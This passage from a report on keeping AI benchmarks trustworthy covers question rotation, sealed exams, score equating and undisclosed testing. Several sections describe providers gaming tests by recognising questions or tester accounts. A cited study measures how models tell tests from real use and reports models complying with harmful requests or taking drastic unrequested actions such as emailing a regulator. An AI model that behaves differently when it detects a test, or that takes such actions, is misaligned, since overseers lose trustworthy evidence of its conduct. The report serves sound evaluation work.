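A question counted as solved if any model got it right in any attempt. Only two questions remained unsolved by the time the collection came out, but that doesn't mean a model would score 98% in ordinary use. In six weeks, 49 experts produced about two questions each, which would be a slow way to supply a monthly panel.

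### Questions from templates

Templates solve the problem of supplying new questions, because one template can produce thousands. A tester can write "A shop sells $a$ boxes of $b$ pencils and then $c$ single pencils" and have a program choose the numbers and calculate the answer as $ab + c$. ArxivRollBench applies the same idea to text by keeping its three formats the same while changing the papers.

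Liang and colleagues checked whether regenerating a set changes its difficulty. They produced 32 versions from the same computer-science papers and tested Llama 3 8B on each. Its scores spanned about 2.5 points, with a standard deviation below 1 point. But Llama 3 8B had scored only 22.9% on the sentence-ordering questions, about what guessing would give. A model that guesses will get similar scores on easy and hard sets, so a stronger model would have been a better check.

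A developer who knows the template can generate as many practice questions as the tester can. A provider that has learned the template can also easily recognise versions it has never received. In the exposure example, the 30% risk would then apply to each template rather than each question. If the tester replaced every question in every wave but kept the same templates, 99% of the panel would still be recognisable after 12 waves.

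Language models can supply more variety. For Bench Labs' *The 7-2026 generation*, a small project's test from July 2026, models wrote questions without being told what they were for, and models from a different family checked the answers. A script then put the questions into a fixed format, so the wording varied but the layout could still make the test recognisable. The companies running the models that wrote the questions had also seen the drafts.

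### Rotation from a reserve

A tester can write a large pool of questions at the start and hold some back. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) does this with 1,670 items on Thai law, taken from the decisions of three courts. It publishes 498 items, keeps 500 private for the leaderboard, and holds the other 672 in reserve to replace the private test if it leaks.

Because the public and private sets are alike from the start, a new model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it. Across 13 models, scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, and never by more than 0.16. SWE-Bench Pro's public and commercial tasks are not matched, so a gap between scores on them is much harder to interpret.

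The reserve can supply one full replacement, but apparently not with the same mix of subjects. The private test has 29 or 30 items from each of 17 fields of law, and the public set follows the same pattern. Adding a third such set would require at least 87 items per field in total, and eight fields have fewer. Securities and finance has only 56, so the first two sets would use nearly all of them.

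Waiting for a leak before replacing questions is also risky when the concern is recognition, because a tester may notice if someone posts the questions online but not if a provider stores them. Replacing some questions on a schedule doesn't depend on noticing either. At 125 questions per wave, the reserve would last five waves.

Some providers have probably already received parts of the reserve. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models on all 1,670 items on their own processors, but they used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to mark the answers. That marking would have involved material from every item, including the reserve. They had also used Claude to turn the court decisions into questions. Nothing suggests that any company kept or misused this material. Still, a tester who wants a reserve that no provider has seen has to write, check and mark it without those providers'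 services.

### A sealed exam

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji propose an occasional exam, modelled on the international school olympiads, in which nobody can prepare for particular questions. It would work as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including time limits and how they will calculate scores.
2. Outside authors submit tasks. The organisers select and seal a set, then publish a digital fingerprint of it so that others can later check that nobody changed it.
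3. Entrants freeze their models before anyone reveals a task. For an open-weight model, they hand over a package that the organisers can run. For a closed-weight model, the provider gives access through an API and commits to a version.
4. The organisers test every entry with the same software and settings.
5. They publish the results, followed by the tasks and the marking code.

Even the types of task stay secret until the exam, so a developer can't train for a familiar format. A developer can still build 27 variants of a model, but has to choose one before seeing any of their scores. Publishing everything after the exam also lets outsiders find faulty questions, which they can't do with a permanently private set.

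The exam gives much stronger evidence about open-weight models than closed ones. Anyone can rerun the exact open-weight file that was tested on the published tasks. With a closed model, the organisers know only which version the provider promised to use. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that a provider could secretly route requests to a different model despite this promise, and they would label closed-model results as less certain. They also suggest repeating a few questions to see whether the model changes during the exam. However, the provider would know when the exam was taking place and which requests belonged to it, so it could use a special model throughout, which the repeated questions wouldn't detect.

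The exam also cannot show what happens later. A provider could serve the examined model on exam day and replace it the next morning. Cruz and Aji suggest that even one exam a year would be useful, but Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring suggests that hosted models can change more often. A tester who suspected a change could repeat the published exam. A much lower score would be good evidence that the service had got worse, but an unchanged score would prove little, because the provider could now recognise the questions.

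Cruz and Aji haven't yet run such an event. Scores from a small one would depend heavily on which tasks the organisers chose, so Cruz and Aji recommend reporting results for each task as well as an overall score.

### What new questions leave unchanged

Exposure is only one route to recognition. Suppose a provider can recognise half of all new questions by their format, regardless of whether it has seen them before. If the tester replaces a quarter of the panel each wave, the recognisable share is then

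$$1 - 0.5 \times (1 - 0.37) \approx 68\%,$$

compared with 37% when only exposure matters. Replacing the whole panel every wave would lower it to 50% and no further. If the provider recognises the tester's account, it can recognise every question on its first appearance.

A tester therefore has to change more than the questions. Changing the format can help, but it may also change the difficulty, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

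### Cost and quality control

GSM1k's 1,205 usable problems cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 each. A 500-question panel that replaces a quarter of its questions every month needs 1,500 new ones a year, which would cost about $225,000 at that price. School arithmetic is among the cheaper subjects, so a panel of expert questions would probably cost more.

Running the tests can be expensive too. In the NitiBench+ setting where models search the law themselves, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $1.736 per item. At that rate, one run of the 500-item private test costs about $870, while three runs of all 1,670 items would cost about $8,700. Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose the smaller set partly so they could afford to add new models.

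Checking questions takes a lot of work, and errors still get through. To create SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which comes to about ten reviews per problem kept. It later examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The rate among all 500 is probably lower because OpenAI deliberately picked difficult problems, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the set.

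AI can now do some of this checking. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, an automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249. The AI-assisted process found most of the broken tasks but was more lenient, particularly about tests that accept incomplete solutions.

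A rushed batch of new questions can distort a panel's scores as much as recognition does. Suppose a model solves 80% of sound questions and no broken ones, and 10% of the existing panel is broken. If 30% of a new batch is broken, the model will score 56% on it, compared with 72% on the existing panel. Replacing a quarter of the panel with that batch lowers the overall score by 4 points, although the model hasn't changed. LiveBench had to remove one of its reasoning tasks in June 2024 because its program was misreading the answers.

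### When to retire a test

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, 18 months after it released the set. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. If the set's 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve, a model could score at most 83.6% without cheating, which left little room to measure further progress.

There was also direct evidence that models had seen the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in conversations of up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. Gemini gave the wording and solution of one task from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best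 score.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder notes that calling a benchmark contaminated can cast doubt on rivals' scores, especially those of open-weight models. But OpenAI's evidence implicated its own model too, and the company published examples that others could check. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit. Without those verdicts, other testers can't remove the same faulty tasks and recalculate their scores.

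An owner can avoid some of this suspicion by setting retirement rules before anyone knows whom they will favour. SWE-bench Verified suggests three signs to watch for:

| Sign | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| The best models' scores bunch together | Add harder questions |
| Most of the remaining failures come from faulty questions | Repair or remove those questions and recalculate past scores |
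| Models can reproduce questions or answers | Replace the exposed questions, or the whole set if exposure is widespread |

Waiting for scores to level off isn't enough to catch faulty questions promptly. OpenAI discovered how many of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken only after the best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Regular audits could have found the faults earlier.

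An owner who retires a private test set can publish it along with its past scores and any known faults. Others can then check the old results, and testers can compare models' scores on the sound questions, now familiar, with their scores on new ones.

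## Keeping scores comparable when the questions change

Once a tester replaces questions, a change in a model's score can come from the model or from the test. Suppose a model scores 70% on one version of a panel and 68% on the next. The model may have got slightly worse, or the new questions may be harder, in which case it may even have improved. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) lists this loss of comparability and the extra cost as drawbacks of refreshing a test. Exam boards faced the same problem long before AI developers did, and they use equating, a statistical adjustment that makes scores from different versions of a test comparable.

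### Methods from exams and surveys

If a tester writes all the questions at the start and splits them at random into several versions, no version is systematically harder than another, though chance still makes them differ a little. If a model gets 70% of the questions right, its scores on two random sets of 500 typically differ by 2.9 points (one standard deviation). Splitting the questions within each subject reduces this difference, as in NitiBench+, where models scored almost the same on the public and private sets. But random splitting can't help with questions written a year later.

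The tester can keep some questions the same from one version to the next. These are called anchor items. If a model does better on the anchor items than it did last time, it has probably improved. If it does worse on the new questions than on anchor items that look equally difficult, the new questions are probably harder than they look.

The US Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, drops it for eight and then interviews it for another four. Three quarters of the households in any month were therefore also in the previous month's sample, and half were in the sample a year earlier. A panel that replaces a quarter of its questions before each wave has the same three-quarters overlap from one wave to the next.

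Overlap makes changes easier to measure, because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for a model in both waves. If a model scores $p$ on $n$ questions, the tester keeps a share $s$ of them, and the results on a repeated question have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the change in score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1 - p)}{n}(1 - s\rho)}.$$

Take two 500-question test sets that share three quarters of their questions, with a score of 70% on each and a correlation of 0.8 between results on the shared questions. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 if every question is replaced. With no overlap, each set would need 1,250 questions to bring the standard error down to 1.8 points.

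The survey also has a well-known flaw in that repeating the questions affects the results. People in their first interview tend to report more unemployment than people who have answered before. Repeating a tester's questions could affect benchmark results much more if the provider stores them.

Testers can also run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Before the survey adopted a new questionnaire in 1994, the government ran both versions for a year and a half. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) similarly recommends that when a benchmark for AI agents changes, testers run some of the same systems under both versions, on the same tasks where possible. Without that comparison, anyone who adds new results to an old ranking is assuming that the revision affected every system equally.

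This method works better with language models than with people. A student who takes two versions of an exam gets tired and learns from the first, whereas taking the first version doesn't affect how a model with fixed weights answers the second. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) has every model answer every question, so the models' answers link the different sets of questions.

### Mean equating with reference models

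The simplest adjustment is mean equating. The same group of models takes both versions, and the tester adds the difference between the group's average scores to each new score:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x_{\text{new}} + (\bar{x}_{\text{old}} - \bar{x}_{\text{new}}).$$

For an API panel, the best group to use is a set of reference models, whose weights the tester holds and runs unchanged. Suppose several such open-weight models average 62% on the old panel and 57% on the new one. Since the models are the same, the new panel must be 5 points harder for them. The API model that went from 70% to 68% therefore has an adjusted score of 73%, a gain of about 3 points, although its raw score fell.

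The gain has a margin of error. No two models find exactly the same questions hard, so suppose that each model's change in score typically differs from the average by 2 points, even if the model hasn't changed. With four reference models, the standard error of the API model's gain is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + \frac{2^2}{4}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points},$$

and a gain of 3 points could easily be luck. Using 16 reference models would reduce the error only to 2.1 points, because most of it comes from the API model itself. Longer panels would help more.

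The reference models run locally, so this method also lets the tester find out how hard the new panel is before any provider has seen it.

### The Rasch model

Mean equating assumes that the new panel is harder by the same number of points for every model. That can't be true for very strong models, since one that scored 97% on the new panel would get an adjusted score of 102%. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, avoids this problem by estimating the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, only the difference between them matters:

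$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}.$$

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the test taker's ability is 1 unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is 2 units above.

To see what this does to the example, suppose for simplicity that all the questions on a panel are equally difficult. The reference models' drop from 62% to 57% then means that difficulty has increased by about 0.21 units. The same increase affects other models differently:

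| Score on the old panel | Expected score on the new panel | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.8% | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 44.8% | 5.2 points |
| 62% | 57.0% | 5.0 points |
| 70% | 65.5% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 88.0% | 2.0 points |
| 95% | 93.9% | 1.1 points |

An unchanged API model should have scored 65.5%, so its actual score of 68% is a gain of 2.5 points. Mean equating was off by only half a point here, but it would have been off by nearly 4 points for a model that started at 95%.

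Anchor items can put two versions on one scale in the same way. The formula uses only differences, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a tester who analyses each version separately can set the average difficulty to zero both times. Suppose the anchor items have an average difficulty of −0.2 on the old version's scale and −0.6 on the new one's. The anchors haven't changed, so they look easier only because the other new questions are harder. The tester converts abilities with

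$$\text{ability}_{\text{old scale}} = \text{ability}_{\text{new scale}} + (\bar{b}_{\text{old}} - \bar{b}_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the anchors' average difficulty on each scale. The correction is −0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.4. A model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale has 0.9 on the old one, which means that it would get about 62% of average new questions right and 71% of average old ones.

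The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* singles out the Rasch model partly because, under that model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability. Two AI models with the same score on the same questions therefore get the same ability estimate. More flexible versions of item response theory also estimate how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can then get different ability estimates, depending on which questions they missed. These versions may fit the data better, but a tester who publishes the results will find the Rasch model easier to defend to a provider that thinks its ranking is unfair.

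### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a similar method to put whole benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the approach behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that model $m$ scores

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))}$$

on benchmark $b$. $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. The method can cope with this as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common. If models A and B took one benchmark, and models B and C took a harder one, B's two scores make it possible to compare A with C.

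As one check on their results, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that METR estimates it can complete half the time. The capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, while scores on GPQA alone accounted for 75%. Ho and colleagues also left out random groups of benchmarks 100 times. The estimated rate of progress of the best models barely changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year compared with 0.55 for the full set.

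This is good evidence that one number can summarise broad progress, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to detect small changes in a single service. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved locating pictures, so a new mix of benchmarks could change a model's score even if the model stayed the same. Ho and colleagues also used the method to look for sudden accelerations, and in simulated data with perfectly steady progress it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

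They also checked for gaming by estimating models' capabilities twice, once using benchmarks that leading developers had reported in their own publications and once using benchmarks that none of those developers had reported. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This gives some reassurance that developers aren't training for the tests they advertise but, like Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores, reveals little about whether models recognise the tests.

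According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information. The index reports a 90% interval for each model. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Moving from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on the WeirdML benchmark, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A rise of 5 percentage points in accuracy can therefore reflect very different improvements on different tests.

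Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's index score may change even if nobody has retested the model, because each update re-estimates everything together. Readers should therefore compare scores from the same update. The two models that fix the scale are also both closed-weight. If a provider withdraws one, nobody outside the company can run it on a new benchmark, and if the provider changes it without announcing it, later results will belong to a different model.

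Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Although the two indexes share a method, their scores aren't directly comparable because the internal and public data overlap too little.

### Analysing single questions

Other researchers apply item response theory to individual questions. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses the Rasch model to choose questions suited to each language model, so fewer are needed. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of some anchor questions from a set of reference models. When they add a new dataset, they estimate the difficulty of its questions while holding the earlier values fixed, so old results don't change as the collection grows.

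Choosing the most informative questions also lets a tester send fewer of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites a study that cut six benchmarks from a total of 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. The rest can stay hidden from providers. But a tester who always picks the most informative questions will keep sending the same ones, so those will become recognisable first.

These methods need good data. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and found significant and varied weaknesses in how well they measure ability. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual software was designed for human exams. AI benchmarks typically have far more questions and fewer test takers, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. With six reference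 models, difficulty estimates for individual questions may therefore be less reliable than they look. The average difficulty of a whole panel is easier to estimate.

### When a new version affects models differently

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether revised benchmarks had shifted every model's results equally. For models with scores on both versions, he fitted

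$$g(\text{new score}) = \alpha + \beta\,g(\text{old score}),$$

where $g$ converts the scores to a suitable scale. If $\beta$ is 1, the revision added or subtracted the same amount for every model. If it isn't, the revision also stretched or squeezed the differences between them.

METR's time horizons come in two versions, 1.0 and 1.1, and seven models had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope $\beta$ of the 1.1 horizons against the 1.0 horizons was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it would be about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. Someone who switched versions without noticing this could mistake a doubling every six months for a doubling every five months.

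The slope also depends on the scale used. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and found a slope of 1.31 with raw percentages but 0.98 on the logit scale, which the Rasch model uses. It is therefore more plausible on the logit scale that scores shift by the same amount for every model. But with only six or seven models, these comparisons could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 models, and recommends choosing them to cover the whole range of earlier scores.

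Reference models may not cover that range. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that the best model on NitiBench+ scores 7.78 out of 10, while the best open-weight model scores 6.39. A tester who uses open-weight models to equate two versions of a test has to assume that the relationship between the versions also holds at higher scores. Reference models that were useful two years ago may also fail nearly every question on a new, harder panel.

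Changing the mix of subjects causes errors in score comparisons even among equally able models. If a new panel has more programming questions and the reference models are weak at programming, their scores will make the panel look harder than it is for an API model that programs well. Keeping the mix of subjects constant is a simple way to guard against this.

Contamination of the reference models can also mislead the tester. If 2 points of their 62% came from memorised answers to the old public questions, the new panel is only 3 points harder, and the API model has gained about 1 point instead of 3. Reference models that finished training before the old panel existed avoid this problem, as the older models did in the GSM1k study.

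### Evidence from unchanged models

The best test of the reference-model idea comes from Chatbot Arena, where the voting changed although the models did not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models with fixed versions. Visitors could vote that both answers were bad, and for the same pair of models the share who did so rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and the average went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

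Someone who followed a single model would have concluded that it was getting worse. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted it. This correction, based on unchanged models, removed about 86% of the false decline, reducing the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This is strong evidence that the method can remove a shift that affects all models alike, though the study didn't test whether it works with a new set of questions.

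Some of the fixed versions in this study were closed models that their providers had promised not to change. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared among open-weight models, so hidden changes to the closed ones can't explain it. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Comparisons between models were therefore more stable than judgements of whether an answer was good enough.

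A similar problem affects panels that use a language model to mark answers, since the marker may change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the model regularly re-mark a fixed set of items that people have already marked. Because the items and the human marks never change, any change in the model's marks must come from the model.

### When a provider recognises the anchors

Anchor items are the most useful questions for comparing versions of a test, but the tester has to repeat them, and each repetition gives a provider another chance to learn them. This makes them the questions a provider is most likely to recognise.

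Memorised anchor questions can make new questions look harder than they are. Truong and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved all 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of 10 recent ones. A tester who used the older problems as anchors might conclude that the new ones were impossibly hard.

Conditional treatment can do the same to a private panel. Suppose the provider whose strong configuration scores 80% and whose cheap one scores 70% recognises none of the questions in the first wave. In the second wave, the tester keeps some questions as anchors and adds new ones of equal difficulty, which the provider doesn't recognise.

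| What the provider does in the second wave | Anchor score | Score on new questions | What the tester concludes | What happens to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 90% of the anchors | Rises from 70% to 79% | 70% | The model gained 9 points, and the new questions are 9 points harder | Nothing changes |
| Recognises half the anchors and uses a worse cheap configuration that scores 60% | Stays at 70% | 60% | The model is unchanged, and the new questions are 10 points harder | They lose 10 points |

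Equating produces a false improvement in the first case, where there was no real change, and hides a 10-point decline in the second. If the anchors had not been recognised, they would have given the correct result in both cases.

The tester's mistake is judging how hard the new questions are from one provider's answers. Results from reference models, or from many unrelated providers, would show that the old and new questions are equally hard. The tester would then need another explanation for the provider's better results on the anchors, and could look for one by comparing local and API scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

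### Checking anchors for drift

An anchor has drifted if its difficulty has changed relative to the others. A tester can check for this in four steps:

1. Estimate each anchor's difficulty separately in the old and new waves.
2. Subtract the old value from the new one.
3. Compare each change with the median change.
4. Set aside any anchor whose change is far from the median, and recalculate the link between the two versions.

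Suppose the changes in difficulty for five anchors are −0.05, 0.02, −0.01, 0.04 and −0.90. The last question has become much easier, so a model that used to have a 60% chance of answering it correctly now has about a 79% chance. If the tester keeps this question, the average change is −0.18, which is enough to distort a score of 70% by nearly 4 points. If the tester drops it, the average change is zero.

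The check needs results for each question, which benchmark owners often don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should, so that others can identify contaminated or outdated questions and decide which to keep. The check also needs enough answers. A provider's answer to one question is just right or wrong, so a tester who suspects one provider has to pool its results over many anchors, perhaps grouped by how often the provider has received them.

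Anchors can also drift because the correct answers change. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked their earlier benchmark of Thai law and found that 2.3% of its citations were out of date after two years, including the section on the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand had amended. If the answer key isn't updated, a model that knows the current law will be marked wrong on such a question, and the anchor will seem to have become harder. Mathematics questions are safer anchors in this respect than questions about law or current events.

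The median check cannot detect a provider that recognises all the anchors equally well, because the anchors all become easier together and none stands out. The tester needs a comparison from outside the anchor set. If the reference models' scores on the anchors stay the same while the API model's score rises sharply, either the API model has improved or the provider has recognised the anchors. New questions of known difficulty can distinguish these explanations, because a real improvement should raise the API model's score on those as well.

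### How linking errors add up

Each link between two versions has its own error, and a long series combines them. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the error after $k$ links has a standard deviation of

$$1.5\sqrt{k} \text{ points}.$$

After nine links, which a panel that changes every month would reach in nine months, the standard error is 4.5 points. The 95% margin of error is then almost 9 points either way, too wide to show whether a service has become slightly better or worse. The standard error of 1.5 points for a single link is realistic for a good anchor set. Under the earlier assumptions of a 70% score and a correlation of 0.8, achieving it takes about 375 shared questions, or three quarters of a 500-question panel.

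Errors that always go in the same direction add up faster than random ones. If recognised anchors inflate every link by 1.5 points, the total error after nine links is 13.5 points, whereas random errors of that size would typically total 4.5. Adding questions reduces random error but not this bias.

Reference models make the long series unnecessary. A tester can compare the first version and the tenth directly by running the same frozen models on both. If that comparison also has an error of 1.5 points, the total error is 1.5 points instead of 4.5. Frozen models eventually become too weak to be useful, so the tester should add stronger ones before retiring the old ones, and run both groups on the same panel at least once. That adds a link, but perhaps only every year or two.

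### Anchors or reference models

A private anchor set is small and cheap. Reference models require hardware, but the cost isn't prohibitive. Akarajaradwong and colleagues needed only four data-centre processors for their 13 open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion weights.

| | Small private anchor set | Locally run reference models |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The questions | The models |
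| What providers see repeatedly | The anchors | Nothing |
| Main source of error | Recognition, and too few questions | Different strengths, or memorised old questions |
| Use with the strongest closed models | Direct, if some anchors are hard enough | Requires an assumption about models above the reference range |
| Main cost | Writing and protecting the questions | Hardware and stable software |

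Reference models are a better basis for the scale than anchor questions. Under the earlier assumptions, 50 anchors would give an error of about 4 points per link, which is more than the API model's gain of 3 points. An accurate link would need hundreds of anchors, and every wave would expose them again.

A small anchor set is still useful as an occasional check. The tester could send it once a year, to limit exposure, and compare the score change on those questions with the change estimated from the reference models. If the two differ greatly, the tester could check whether the API model recognises the anchor questions, or whether it differs from the reference models in a particular subject.

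Neither method corrects a score that the provider has inflated across the whole panel, for instance after recognising the tester's account. The tester can still use the reference models to measure the new panel's difficulty correctly and compare the two scores accurately, but both scores will be too high.

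## Hiding the test from the provider

If a provider recognises a tester's account, it can inflate the whole panel's score, even if the questions are new. Testers can try to hide who they are, what they are asking or which answers they will count. Cryptography and special hardware can let a provider prove which model it ran, but only if the provider agrees to take part.

| Method | What it hides from the provider | What it can show | What it leaves open |
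|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed account | Who is asking | How the service treats an apparently ordinary customer | Wording or timing may reveal the test |
| Realistic test | That the text belongs to a test | How the model behaves when it is less likely to suspect a test | The account may reveal the test |
| Oblivious audit | Which questions count | That the provider fixed its answers before the auditor chose among them | The provider knows that an audit is under way |
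| Double-blind evaluation | The questions and answers | How one particular model handles questions its provider can't see | Customers may get a different model |
| Attested serving (hardware-signed evidence of what is running) | Nothing about the test | Which software and weights answered a request | Customers who don't check may get something else |
| Proofs on random requests | Which requests the auditor will check | How closely an answer fits the promised model | The provider may recognise the auditor |

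### Testing as an ordinary customer

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has what it calls a mystery shopper policy. Developers sometimes give the firm private access to a model, but co-founder Micah Hill-Smith acknowledged in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that this may not be the model customers get. The firm therefore registers accounts that don't use its own web domain and runs its quality and speed tests through them. It tells developers about the policy, and Hill-Smith said none had objected, because they all want to believe their competitors can't manipulate the results.

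The policy is a sensible deterrent because the hidden account may expose a provider that gives the firm's known account a better model. But a hidden account doesn't disguise the questions. At the time of the interview, the firm's main index included GPQA, whose questions are public, so a provider could recognise their wording whichever account sent them.

Timing can reveal the firm too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's speed tests should reflect what customers experience. The firm runs them every six hours, and its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* lists single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens among the standard workloads. If the hidden accounts follow the same timetable, a provider could look for that pattern.

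A tester could also measure conditional treatment directly by sending the same new questions first from a hidden account and then from its own named one. Contamination and difficulty affect both scores equally, so they cancel out. Because the tester doesn't need a local copy of the model, the comparison works even when a developer serves its own closed-weight model.

Suppose a provider always recognises the named account but recognises only 10% of the hidden account's requests. With the earlier strong and cheap configurations, which score 80% and 70%, the named account would score 80% and the hidden one 71%. Giving both accounts the same questions also makes the test more sensitive. If the two accounts' results on a question have a correlation of 0.5, about 180 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point gap. With different questions for each account, the tester would need about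 355 per account.

The tester has to use the hidden account first, because the provider could otherwise recognise the questions when they arrive again. Afterwards the provider can link the two accounts through their shared questions, so the tester needs a new hidden account for the next wave. Undisclosed testing may break a provider's terms of service. If the two scores are equal, the provider may still have recognised the questions' format both times.

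### Making a test resemble real use

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make behavioural tests harder for models to recognise. They used Petri, the tool in which one model plays the user and probes another. Their main method improves each message before the tested model sees it:

1. The probing model writes four versions of its next message.
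2. A separate copy of the tested model criticises each version and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The probing model rewrites the message, and the copy picks the more realistic of the old and new versions. Each version goes through two such rounds.
4. The four surviving versions compete in pairs until one is left.

To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model two complete transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the test. Tests indistinguishable from real use would score 50%.

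| Model | Ordinary Petri test | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

A win rate of 26% means that Sonnet 4.6 still picked out the real conversation 74% of the time, roughly equivalent to an AUROC of 0.74. Under the assumptions used earlier for detectors, a provider that used Sonnet to catch 90% of such tests could inflate its score by about 6.0 points before the rewriting and 2.6 points after it. Rewriting helps much less against the stronger Opus 4.8, where the inflation would fall only from 8.5 points to 6.9. These figures are rough, partly because comparing two transcripts side by side may be easier than judging one alone.

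The more natural conversations tended to drift away from what the researchers wanted to test, especially with GPT-5.5, whose score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 also went along more often with harmful requests that were part of routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried much longer tests that used a similar amount of computing, which found more worrying behaviour but were less realistic.

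Their second method is to run the model inside a real coding agent such as Claude Code, which adds its own instructions and tools. Programmers usually use these models through such an agent, but Petri normally only imitates one. Using the real agent raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate on a small set of coding tests from 9% to 21%. GPT-5.5's rose from 0.1% to 3%, and to 9% when the researchers also rewrote the messages. The gains for the other three models were too small to be statistically significant.

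When the researchers started tests with the first messages from 50 real Claude Code sessions, neither method alone brought the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 up to 20%. Even with the right software and a genuine task, a simulated session evidently differs from a real one in ways that the models can detect.

A tester can simulate less by starting from recorded conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one such method, LURE, which replays a real session and adds a test request at the end. In OpenAI's method, researchers take the openings of real conversations, remove personal details and have a new model write the next reply. Models then suspect a test about as often as they do in production. But the provider holds most of these conversations, so an outside tester has to find users willing to donate theirs or use a public collection, whose wording a provider can look up.

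These measurements all concern whether the model can detect a test. The provider can still see which account sent the prompts and when, so a realistic test also needs an account that isn't disclosed as the evaluator's.

### Hiding which questions count

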